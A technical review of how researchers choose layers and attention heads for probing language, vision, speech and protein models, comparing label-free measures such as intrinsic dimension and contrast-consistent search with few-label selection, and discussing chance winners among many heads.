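Researchers usually use the last layer, which common software makes easy to extract. But its vectors must help predict the next token, and they may hold less about the text's meaning than vectors from earlier layers. In *Reading Between the Layers*, Batra, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026) trained probes at every layer of 25 text models. In encoders such as BERT, the best layer beat the last by 3.0 points on average, and the last layer was the best in only 23.5% of cases.

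A fixed middle layer is also a weak default, because the best layer depends partly on how the researcher turns a text into a single vector. The best layer was usually early (61.1% of runs) when Batra and colleagues averaged the vectors of all tokens, but usually late (66.8%) when they used the vector of the special token that represents the whole text in BERT-like encoders.

The best depth also varies between models. *LAYERSCOPE* (Arcos-Holzinger, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models that process video, most of which also process text. In Gemma 4, which generates text, videos clustered best by activity at layer 13, where the clustering score (on a scale from 0 to 1) was 0.168 higher than at the last layer. Qwen3-VL-Embedding, which was trained to produce vectors for searching and sorting, did best at its last layer.

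In some recent language models, a middle layer works well. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, decided in advance to read three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters at about 44% of their depth. When they then compared ten depths, the chosen layer's AUROC, averaged over three concepts including truthfulness and sentiment, was within 0.004 of the best layer's in every model. AUROC is the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance.

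### Three measures of a layer's geometry

Suppose a program runs $N$ unlabelled texts through a model and saves one vector $z_i$ per text at each layer, usually from the last token. Each layer's vectors form the rows of a matrix $Z$.

Yang and colleagues computed **effective rank** from a head's weights. RankMe applies the same formula to the singular values of $Z$, so it measures how many directions the vectors use when the model processes actual texts. The usual rule picks the layer with the highest RankMe, because classes are more likely to be separable when the vectors spread over more directions. However, RankMe also counts directions that have nothing to do with the task.

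**Curvature** measures how sharply the path from token to token bends. If $h_t$ is the vector at token $t$ of a text with $T$ tokens, and $v_t = h_t - h_{t-1}$ is the step that leads to it, the curvature is the average angle between consecutive steps:

$$\kappa = \frac{1}{T-2}\sum_{t=3}^{T} \arccos\left(\frac{v_{t-1}^\top v_t}{\lVert v_{t-1}\rVert\,\lVert v_t\rVert}\right)$$

Curvature is 0 degrees for a straight path and 90 degrees for a path that turns a right angle at every token. The rule picks the layer with the lowest curvature, on the hypothesis that a straighter path indicates compressed information.

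**Intrinsic dimension** is the number of coordinates needed to describe where the vectors lie. Vectors of 4,096 numbers may all lie close to a curved surface, which needs only two. The TwoNN estimator uses the distances from each vector to its nearest neighbour, $r_{i,1}$, and its second nearest, $r_{i,2}$. In $D$ dimensions, the ratio of the two exceeds a value $x$ with probability $x^{-D}$, provided the density of points is roughly constant nearby. The maximum-likelihood estimate is then

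$$\hat D = \frac{N}{\sum_i \ln \mu_i}, \qquad \mu_i = \frac{r_{i,2}}{r_{i,1}}$$

In two dimensions, the second neighbour is typically 41% farther away than the first. In 20 dimensions it is only 3.5% farther away.

It isn't obvious whether a high or a low intrinsic dimension is better. Earlier work on language models favoured layers with a high intrinsic dimension. But *A Comparative Study of Label-free Representation Quality Metrics in Deep Learning* (Arputharaj, Jönsson and Eilertsen, 2026) compared 260 image models and found that a lower intrinsic dimension went with higher accuracy on all six datasets in its main comparison, with rank correlations from −0.18 to −0.76. The study compared the final outputs of different models, so it doesn't directly contradict a rule for choosing between the layers of one model, but it does show that a high intrinsic dimension is not a sign of quality in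 general.

### The first effective peak of intrinsic dimension

Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection*, tested all three measures on detecting wrong answers and faulty summaries. They trained a small neural network at each layer to tell correct outputs from incorrect ones, then checked how well the network performed at the layer each measure selected. For comparison, they included three measures that need labels: the network's validation loss, the size of its gradient relative to its weights, and the consistency of the gradients.

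None of these rules was reliable. Choosing the layer with the lowest curvature worked very well for question answering in Mistral-7B-Instruct but poorly for summaries in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The layer with the highest intrinsic dimension was often a very late one.

The curves of intrinsic dimension suggested a better rule. They tend to have one peak in the middle layers and another, often higher, near the output. Wang and colleagues hypothesise that the vectors at the earlier peak are rich in meaning, while those at the later one are complex because the model is bringing back details of wording to predict the next token. Their rule therefore picks the first effective peak:

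1. Estimate the intrinsic dimension $D_\ell$ at every layer, and list the local peaks from the earliest layer to the latest.
2. Discard a peak at layer $\ell$ if the curve rises at every step from layer $\ell+1$ to layer $\ell+w$ and ends above $D_\ell$. Near the output, the window stops at the last layer.
3. Choose the earliest remaining peak. If none remains, choose the earliest of all.

An invented model with 12 layers might have this curve:

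| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic dimension | 5 | 8 | 7 | 9 | 12 | 15 | 13 | 11 | 10 | 14 | 18 | 16 |

The peaks are at layers 2, 6 and 11. With $w = 3$, the rule discards layer 2 because the next three values (7, 9 and 12) rise and end above 8. It chooses layer 6, after which the curve keeps falling. Choosing the layer with the highest intrinsic dimension would have given layer 11.

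A longer window can make the rule less strict, because the curve has to rise without interruption for longer before the rule discards a peak. With $w = 7$, the rule would choose the small bump at layer 2. Wang and colleagues used $w = 7$ for their main results and found that the window length hardly mattered on their data, so real curves may rarely have such bumps. Plotting the curve for a new model would still help to check for them.

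The table shows average AUROC over five question-answering datasets and two summarisation datasets.

| Rule for choosing the layer | Questions, Llama | Questions, Mistral | Summaries, Llama | Summaries, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest effective rank | 0.686 | 0.739 | 0.592 | 0.701 |
| Lowest curvature | 0.697 | 0.847 | 0.571 | 0.741 |
| Highest intrinsic dimension | 0.684 | 0.807 | 0.600 | 0.734 |
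| First effective peak | 0.725 | 0.853 | 0.608 | 0.771 |
| Lowest validation loss (needs labels) | 0.725 | 0.846 | 0.591 | 0.712 |

The first effective peak has the best average in every column, but its lead over validation loss is very small on questions and larger on summaries, especially in Mistral. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, choosing by validation loss gave a clearly better layer in Llama (0.786 compared with 0.752).

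The rule removes the need for labels only when choosing a layer. The network that detects hallucinations still learns from answers marked as right or wrong, and anyone who has those labels can also use them to compare layers. The rule doesn't save much computation either. Estimating the intrinsic dimension at all 32 layers of Llama took about 10 seconds, while training and checking a network at every layer took about 30. The main reason to use the rule is that it sometimes picks a better layer than a validation set does.

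The choice of token affects detection as well as the choice of layer. Llama often kept writing after it had answered, and sometimes contradicted itself. Reading the vector at the end of the first sentence instead of at the last token improved detection, and cutting the answers off there also helped every other detection method in the comparison. This step needs no labels, only a rule for finding the end of a sentence.

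### The same measures on other tasks

Arcos-Holzinger and colleagues measured regret, the difference between the score at the best layer and the score at the layer a rule picks. They averaged it over 21 comparisons, covering seven models on three tasks that involve recognising or grouping activities in videos. Batra and colleagues reported regret for text encoders, averaged over 383 combinations of model, dataset and settings.

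| Rule | Regret, video models (points) | Regret, text encoders (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Highest effective rank (RankMe) | 1.43 | 2.55 |
| Last layer | 2.49 | 3.00 |
| Lowest intrinsic dimension | 4.47 | – |
| Highest intrinsic dimension | 9.97 | 3.89 |
| Stable Geometry Index | – | 1.80 |

Choosing a layer with RankMe beat using the last layer in both studies, but by about a point or less, and RankMe was among the weaker rules in the hallucination tests. The exact formula matters again, since a variant of effective rank that standardises the coordinates and squares the singular values had a regret of 3.99 points on the video tasks, worse than using the last layer.

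Intrinsic dimension was not consistently correlated with performance, even within one model. In LCO-Embedding-Omni, the rank correlation across layers was +0.94 on a dataset of people making breakfast and −0.66 for grouping videos of sports and other activities. This study estimated the dimension from 100 neighbours instead of two and didn't test the first-peak rule, so its results don't show whether that rule works on video.

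The last row of the table is a combined score by Batra and colleagues. They rescale each quantity over the layers of a model and add four terms:

$$G_\ell = R_\ell + C_\ell + S_\ell + P_\ell$$

- $R_\ell$ is high when a single power law describes the singular values poorly.
- $C_\ell$ rises with the effective rank, and rises faster at high values.
- $S_\ell$ favours a small ratio between the largest and smallest singular values, together with a high intrinsic dimension.
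- $P_\ell$ is a mild preference for depth, proportional to $d^4(1-d)$ before rescaling, where $d$ is the relative depth. It peaks at 80% of the way through the model.

The index picks the layer with the highest sum. In encoders, its choices scored 1.20 points higher than the last layer, out of a possible gain of 3.00. Choosing by effective rank alone gained 0.45. The index's preference for depth reflects earlier studies with labelled data, and removing that preference reduced the gain to 0.73. Batra and colleagues also used these 383 combinations to show that their formula beats its variants, so the gain on new models may be smaller.

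The index helped much less in decoder-only models, which read text from left to right and include most current language models. It gained 0.11 of the 1.60 points available. The main test covered only four of these models, none with more than about 500 million parameters, and used only multiple-choice questions. In a small follow-up on Qwen3.5-4B, the index gained 0.89 points, and another 2.90 were available.

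### Contrast-consistent search

The methods so far choose a layer without labels but still need labels to train the probe. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, trained the probe without labels too. Their method, contrast-consistent search, looks for a direction that behaves like truth in that it gives a statement and its negation opposite values.

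1. Complete each yes–no question with "Yes" to get the text $x^+$ and with "No" to get $x^-$.
2. Save the vector of each text at the chosen layer. Subtract the average of all "Yes" vectors from the "Yes" vectors, and do the same for "No". Otherwise the strongest difference between the groups would be the last word.
3. Train a linear probe that turns each vector into a probability $p$ of being true, by minimising the average of

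$$\big[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\big]^2 + \min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2$$

4. Answer a question by averaging $p(x^+)$ and $1 - p(x^-)$.

The first term of the loss pushes the two probabilities to add up to 1. The second keeps the probe from outputting 0.5 every time. If a probe gives 0.9 to "Yes" and 0.2 to "No", its loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, compared with 0.25 if it gives 0.5 to both.

A probe that is right on every question and one that is wrong on every question both have a loss of zero, so the method separates statements into two groups but doesn't identify which group is true. In their evaluation, Burns and colleagues used whichever assignment was more accurate on the test set. They also propose a way to identify the true group without labels. If two statements fall into different groups, the claim that both are true must be false, so the group containing that claim is the false one.

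The method's accuracy averaged 71.2% over five models and ten datasets. The models' own answers averaged 67.2% after correction for a bias towards one option, and a probe trained with labels reached 83.7%.

These results come from the last layers, but in T5 and UnifiedQA, two encoder-decoder models, the middle layers did better. The difference was greatest when the prompt began with absurd answers to other questions, which lowered the accuracy of UnifiedQA's own answers from 80.4% to 70.9%. The accuracy of probes on the decoder, which produces the output, fell from 81.0% to 73.5%, while the accuracy of probes on the encoder rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. Layers far from the output seem less affected by the text the model is about to generate.

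This kind of method works at the last layer in newer decoder-only models. Maiya, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes*, used a close relative of contrast-consistent search to judge which of two chatbot answers people preferred. Instead of training a probe, they took the direction along which the differences between paired vectors vary most. In Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models, the F1 score was about 0.5 in the early layers, jumped to about 0.8 somewhere in the first half, and stayed high through the last layer. Within each family, the jump came earlier in larger models.

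Probes trained with labels improved gradually over the same layers. Maiya and colleagues suggest that a labelled probe only needs the information to be present, while the label-free probe needs it to be the strongest difference between the two texts. In the layers before the jump, the label-free direction therefore reflects some other difference, and the method has no check that would reveal this to the user.

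Later work avoids the choice of layer. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, search for labels that the model can predict from one another and that don't contradict each other, then fine-tune the model on them. This worked as well as training on correct labels for TruthfulQA and for checking GSM8K solutions. The method also depends on the concept being salient to the model. When the "better" of two poems was defined as the one that mentioned the sun, its accuracy was no higher than guessing.

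### Layers for reading and layers for steering

The best layer for reading a property can be far from the best one for changing it. In *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix*, Bourrel, Issam and Spanakis (2026) studied speech recognition models that make more errors for some groups of speakers. They trained probes at every layer to recognise the speaker's group, then added a vector to move the higher-error group towards the lower-error one.

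In Whisper, a probe predicted the speaker's sex best at layer 9, but steering reduced errors most at layer 23. Across all layers, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and the benefit of steering was 0.004. In HuBERT, another speech model, the best layers for probing and steering on age were 13 and 12, with a correlation of 0.64. Steering lowered the error rate by less than 0.7 percentage points in 18 of 22 follow-up tests and didn't lower it in the other four, so noise may have influenced which layer came out best.

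A change that a probe detects may not help the model either. In Wav2Vec2, a third speech model, steering made the next layer's probe class almost 100% of male speakers as female, up from 8%, but the error rate rose from 36.76% to 36.88%.

Even at a single layer, reading and steering favour different directions. Sadeghi and Becker compared directions of the form

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}\,\Delta\mu$$

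where $\Delta\mu$ is the difference between the average vectors of the two classes and $\Sigma$ describes how much the vectors vary within each class. A small $\lambda$ gives a direction that discounts noisy components, and a large one gives the plain difference. Suppose two classes differ by 1 in each of two components, and the variance within a class is 0.25 in the first and 4 in the second. A probe should weight the first component 16 times as heavily, because the second is so noisy. But moving a typical vector from one class to the other requires the same change in both.

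The researchers compared steering directions at strengths that changed the model's predictions on neutral text by the same amount. For truthfulness and sentiment, the best probe was not the best steering direction in any of the three models. In a sweep over ten depths, the best steering directions were at least as close to the plain difference as the best probes were in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. Someone who finds a good layer with a probe should therefore try the plain difference there before the probe's own direction, and compare several layers by how steering there affects the model's output.

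## Why label-free choice fails and how far a few labels go

A label-free rule chooses a head using only the model $M$ and a set of unlabelled inputs $D$:

$$\hat h = S(M, D)$$

Suppose one task is to judge whether political statements are true, and another is to judge whether the same statements are left-wing. A label-free rule uses the same information for both tasks, so it picks the same head for both. If the tasks have different best heads, the rule picks the wrong head for at least one of them.

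For example, head A might be right 90% of the time about truth and 50% about stance, and head B the reverse. Whichever head the rule picks, accuracy averages 70% over the two tasks, the same as picking at random. Someone with labels for each task could reach 90%. More unlabelled statements don't help, because they would also be the same for both tasks.

Every yes–no task has a counterpart with all the labels reversed. Answers that are 80% right for the task are 20% right for its counterpart, and the average over the two is always 50%. This is why contrast-consistent search does not determine which of its two groups is the true one.

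Something besides the shared inputs must therefore specify the task. This can be labels, a prompt that asks for the property of interest, or an assumption built into the selection rule, such as HeadScore's assumption that useful heads attend to the answer options. The same argument applies to choosing a layer or a direction within a layer.

### Truth and political stance

A prompt is part of the input, so a rule's choice can in principle depend on it. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested whether that is enough, using LIAR, a collection of statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact. Each statement has one label for factual correctness and another for political stance, and the two are uncorrelated. Llama-3.1-8B had to judge the claim that a statement was factually correct in one prompt,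 and the claim that it was politically left-wing in the other.

The researchers compared several ways of getting answers without labels for the task. These included contrast-consistent search, using the direction along which paired vectors differ most, and repeatedly prompting the model with its own earlier answers as examples. They also trained a probe with labels from the much easier task of comparing two numbers.

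When the prompt was about stance, every method matched the stance labels better than the truth labels. When it was about truth, every method still matched the stance labels better, except for ensembles that combined many directions of variation. Similarly, in a test on online comments, nearly all the methods matched the toxicity labels about as well as the sexual-explicitness labels or better, even when the prompt was about whether a comment was sexually explicit.

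Canavan and colleagues attribute this to salience, meaning how strongly a property stands out to the model. In another test, the methods had to pick the correct solution to a mathematics problem from two options. Adding a note that a professor favoured one answer, chosen at random, lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 points. Unusual punctuation in one solution changed accuracy by less than 5 points for most methods, and a different tense by less than 2. These results fit the explanation, but the researchers infer salience from what the methods find rather than measuring it separately.

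The probes in these experiments read a whole layer, so a method that chooses single heads might respond better to the prompt. In *Unlocking Few-Shot Capabilities in LVLMs via Prompt Conditioning and Head Selection*, de Senneville, Bou and colleagues (2026) give some evidence for this from models that process both images and text. They placed photos of birds and aircraft side by side and asked about one or the other. In their examples, the best head for each question attended to the matching object. But they chose each head using labels for its task, so the prompt alone may not have been enough.

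A more specific prompt also helped when labels were available. With four labelled images for each of ten classes, the selected heads classified 90.4% of images correctly after the prompt "Describe this image." Accuracy rose to 92.8% when the prompt asked about the subject, such as a bird's species, and to 94.1% when it also listed the possible classes.

### When label-free choice can work

Label-free selection works when its assumption fits the task, for example when truth is the most prominent difference between the inputs, or when pruning aims to preserve the model's behaviour. RAUQ's attention rule and its validated heads give nearly identical results, which suggests that the choice of heads may also matter little.

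A user without labels can't easily tell whether the assumption holds. Canavan and colleagues mixed mathematics solutions with political opinions that have no objectively correct answer. A good method would give the opinions intermediate scores, but their scores varied about as much as those for mathematics, so the scores indicated similar confidence whether or not a right answer existed.

### Labels inside methods described as unsupervised

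One way to find hidden supervision is to check whether the procedure needs correct answers for this task or a related one. Several methods described as unsupervised, zero-shot or training-free do need them.

Canavan and colleagues report two such steps. They use the layer where contrast-consistent search works best on ordinary mathematics problems, and finding that layer requires labels. For the fully unsupervised probes, they also choose the sign that gives the higher AUROC. An AUROC of 0.4 becomes 0.6, so no probe can score below chance. But a user could choose the sign with very few labels. If a probe separates the classes with 70% accuracy, 20 labels identify the correct sign about 97% of the time.

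In *NoVo*, Ho, Liang and colleagues (2025) call their method zero-shot because the prompt contains no worked examples, but it uses 30 labelled questions to choose heads. They also set this number and the cut-off for heads by testing combinations on labelled training data from several datasets.

The zero-shot classifier of de Senneville and colleagues uses 20 heads chosen on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photos. They state that this ranking needs labels, and they reuse the same heads on 12 other datasets. Another version of their method, described as using four labelled images per class, also has a weight. For each dataset, they set it to the value that gives the highest accuracy on the test images of one sampled task, so this version uses more than four labels per class.

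Labels can also enter through earlier research. Thorstenson (2026), in *Protein contacts are already in the attention*, averages the heads in the last 30% of layers and calls this baseline unsupervised. Thorstenson uses those layers because earlier research found that the relevant heads cluster there, a finding that required comparing heads with known protein structures.

Like RAUQ with its tuned setting, most of these methods need no labels for a new task, but they did use some labels earlier.

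### The luckiest of 1,024 heads

Labels solve the problem of specifying the task, but a small number of them makes it easy to choose a head by luck. Suppose a user has 20 labelled examples, ten from each of two classes, and tests 1,024 heads that all guess independently. The probability that one particular head gets at least 17 right is

$$P(X \ge 17) = \frac{1}{2^{20}}\sum_{k=17}^{20}\binom{20}{k} \approx 0.0013$$

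With 1,024 heads, about 1.3 will reach this score by chance. The best head gets 16.9 right on average, an apparent accuracy of about 85%, but its expected accuracy on new examples is 50%.

The table repeats the calculation for larger samples. The last column shows how often a useful head, with a true accuracy of 70%, would score at least as high as the typical lucky winner.

| Labels | Best of 1,024 guessing heads | Apparent accuracy | Chance that a 70% head scores at least as high |
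|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 17 | 85% | 11% |
| 100 | 66 | 66% | 84% |
| 500 | 286 | 57% | Over 99.9% |

With 20 labels, a head that is right 70% of the time will usually score below at least one head whose true accuracy is at chance, but with 500 labels it will almost always score above them all. A head with a true accuracy of 95% would be much easier to find, so the number of labels needed depends on how accurate the best heads are.

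Real heads give correlated answers. If the 1,024 heads formed 100 groups and all the heads in a group gave the same answers, the best score from 20 labels would average 15.5 instead of 16.9. If every head gave the same answers, it would average 10. Correlation reduces the advantage of the luckiest head, but it also makes lucky heads come in groups. Several similar heads at the top of a ranking are therefore not independent confirmation, and a vote among them won't average out the errors they share.

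A user can allow for these correlations by shuffling the labels and repeating the whole selection many times. Shuffling preserves the correlations between heads but breaks the link between labels and inputs, so the best scores show how high a score can get by chance. Split-half agreement is less useful with 20 labels because each half has only ten.

Reducing the number of candidates helps a lot. Suppose a label-free rule first narrows the choice to ten heads. If all ten were guessing independently, the best would get only 13.4 of 20 right on average, while a head with 70% accuracy gets at least 14 right 61% of the time. The shortlist must contain a useful head, and the rule must not have used the same labels.

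### Protein contacts

Thorstenson gives an unusually direct comparison of head selection with and without labels. Protein language models learn from amino acid sequences much as BERT learns from text. When a protein folds, amino acids far apart in the sequence can end up next to each other. Such a pair is called a contact, and the attention between two positions can help predict whether they form one.

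The main experiment used ESM-2, a protein model with 650 million parameters and 660 heads. The test set was 29 proteins that became available after the model's training data and did not closely resemble known sequences. For a protein of length $L$, each method listed the $L/2$ most likely contacts between amino acids at least 24 positions apart. The score was the share of these that were correct.

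| Method | Labelled proteins | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 660 heads | None | 0.163 |
| Average of the 200 heads in the last 30% of layers | None for this step | 0.303 |
| Changing every amino acid and measuring the response | None | 0.369 |
| Best single head | 50 | 0.396 |
| Regression on all heads | 50 | 0.457 |
| Average of the ten best heads | 50 | 0.459 |

Choosing the right layers nearly doubled the score, and choosing the right head improved it further. Averaging the ten best heads worked as well as fitting a regression to all of them, so the labels helped mostly by identifying the best heads. In its main comparison, the paper reports the same scores for the best head and the ten-head average with only 10 labelled proteins.

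The method in the third row gets good results without labels. It substitutes each of the 19 other amino acids at every position and measures how the model's predictions change at the other positions. The best single head was not significantly better than this method, although the ten-head average was. The method works because the model learned to predict dependence between positions, and contacts are a major cause of that dependence. It needs about $19L$ runs of the model for a protein of length $L$, while reading the heads needs one.

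Very few labelled proteins were enough to find the heads. On an older benchmark, Thorstenson ranked heads using random samples from a pool of 50 proteins. The top ten heads had an average Jaccard index of 0.91 with the full pool's top ten when the sample was three proteins, and 0.99 when it was ten. The resulting contact predictions were equally good at every sample size. The samples came from the same pool as the reference ranking, which makes agreement somewhat more likely.

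Ten proteins also provide much more information than ten yes–no labels. A protein with 200 amino acids has 15,576 pairs at least 24 positions apart, and its known structure provides a label for each pair. These labels are not independent, but they still make a head far less likely to win by luck than in the calculation above.

Labels can't help if no head contains the signal. In ProGen2-xlarge, a protein model that processes sequences from left to right, the best head scored 0.19 on the older benchmark, compared with 0.68 in ESM-2.

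### Twenty labels per class

Mitra, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Few-Shot Vision-Language Classification with Large Multimodal Model Features*, used a small number of labels to turn heads into classifiers. Their method, sparse attention vectors, works as follows:

1. Run the model on 20 labelled examples per class and save each head's output at the last token.
2. For each head, average the outputs in every class.
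3. Classify the same examples by the class average that points in the most similar direction, and keep the 20 heads with the highest accuracy.
4. Let these heads vote on each new example.

The table shows results for LLaVA-OneVision-7B. The benchmarks test detecting hallucinated answers (MHaluBench), detecting unsafe content (VLGuard), visual perception (BLINK), and classifying satellite images (EuroSAT). The fine-tuned model used the same number of examples.

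| Test | Model's own answers | Fine-tuned model | Sparse attention vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| MHaluBench | 34.7% | 78.3% | 80.8% |
| VLGuard | 31.4% | 90.0% | 94.3% |
| BLINK | 45.0% | 47.0% | 51.8% |
| EuroSAT | 66.5% | 85.0% | 86.7% |

The heads did slightly better than fine-tuning on all four tests, with no change to the model's weights. The gains over the model's own answers are harder to interpret, because part of the improvement comes from correcting how the model uses the labels. MHaluBench has two classes, so if every answer named one of them, reversing the answers would have given 65.3% accuracy.

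Step 3 also has a weakness, because it tests each head on the same examples that defined its class averages. Suppose there are two classes and a head's output is 128 independent random numbers. Each example makes up a twentieth of its own class average, which is enough to put about 96% of examples in the right class. Real outputs vary in fewer independent ways, so the effect is smaller, but it can still hide the difference between good and bad heads. Leaving each example out of its class average before classifying it would remove the bias.

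De Senneville and colleagues found that with few labels, many heads classified every labelled example correctly and so tied on accuracy. They therefore used a different classifier and ranked heads by the probability it gave to the correct class. With four labelled images per class, their method averaged 82.4% over 12 datasets, compared with 80.0% for sparse attention vectors, which choose heads by accuracy. A linear probe on the model's final vector, which involves no choice of heads, reached 79.9%, so choosing heads by accuracy brought almost no gain. Because the new method changed both the classifier and the ranking, the ranking may account for only part of its advantage.

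### Norm voting with 30 questions

The NoVo method, short for norm voting, uses an even simpler signal, the length $\lVert r_h \rVert$ of a head's output vector. It appends each possible answer to the question, runs the model, and records this length at the last token. A head can vote for the answer that gives the longest vector or the shortest. The 30 labelled questions determine which rule works better for each head and which heads to keep. The top 15% of heads then vote on new questions.

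On TruthfulQA, this vote among many heads raised the accuracy of Mistral-7B-Instruct from 53.9% to 78.1%, although the 30 questions came from a different dataset, ARC-Easy. The best single head, picked in hindsight, reached 69.8%, and the average head 37.3%. Combining heads therefore improved accuracy in itself, as well as removing the risk of choosing one head that had done well by luck. Ho and colleagues found that the vote works best when the heads make different mistakes.

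The result was also stable. Repeating the selection with 200 random samples gave accuracies on TruthfulQA between 77.2% and 80.8%. Across ten datasets and four models, the standard deviation was at most 1.64 points.

Stable selection doesn't guarantee that the selected heads are more accurate than the model's own output. On HellaSwag, norm voting lowered Mistral's accuracy from 75.3% to 63.4%. It is also unclear how much of the signal is about truth. Removing the full stop at the end of each answer lowered accuracy on TruthfulQA by 25.3 points, so the selected heads depend heavily on punctuation. Users need some labelled questions in the format they will use to decide whether to use the method.

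### Reusing heads

Labels from another task can replace labels for the new one if the tasks are similar enough. Ho and colleagues tested this by selecting Mistral's heads with the full training data of one dataset, then using those heads on another. In SWAG, as in HellaSwag, the task is to identify how a scene continues, while ARC-Easy consists of school science questions and CommonsenseQA 2.0 of yes-no questions.

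| Source of the answer | HellaSwag | CosmosQA | CommonsenseQA 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own output | 75.3% | 31.7% | 61.9% |
| Heads chosen on the same dataset | 70.1% | 68.9% | 61.7% |
| Heads chosen on SWAG | 64.6% | 58.0% | 59.9% |
| Heads chosen on ARC-Easy | 49.6% | 53.7% | 59.9% |

On HellaSwag, heads chosen on SWAG worked much better than heads chosen on ARC-Easy. On CosmosQA, even heads chosen on a different kind of task beat the model's output by more than 20 points, but heads chosen on the right task added at least another 11. On CommonsenseQA 2.0, it hardly mattered which task the heads were chosen on, and none of them helped.

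Heads chosen in image models also work best on tasks similar to the one they were chosen on. The 20 heads that de Senneville and colleagues chose on ImageNet raised the average accuracy of Qwen2-VL on 12 other datasets from 76.1% to 86.2%. Some of that gain comes from comparing internal vectors instead of asking the model for a letter, since the same comparison with the model's final vector reached 81.1%. All these tasks involve recognising what an image shows. Mitra and colleagues detected hallucinations with 55.3% accuracy using heads chosen for detecting unsafe content, compared with 80.8% using heads chosen for detecting hallucinations. An accuracy of 55.3% is poor for a test with two classes, though they present it as evidence that the heads generalise.

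Reusing heads from a related model is riskier, because head numbers don't correspond between models trained separately. ESM-1b and the 650-million-parameter ESM-2 both have 33 layers and 660 heads, but Thorstenson found that the best head for contacts was head 7 of layer 29 in ESM-1b and head 13 of layer 32 in that ESM-2 model. The approximate depth carries over better. In all five sizes of ESM-2, the best head was in one of the last five layers, so a user of a new model in the family has far fewer heads to test.

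A fine-tuned model starts from the original model's weights, so each head keeps its index and may keep its role. The original model's best heads are therefore a reasonable shortlist, although fine-tuning can change what they do. Testing ten such heads on a few labelled examples is much less likely to select one that scores well only by chance than searching all 1,024 again.
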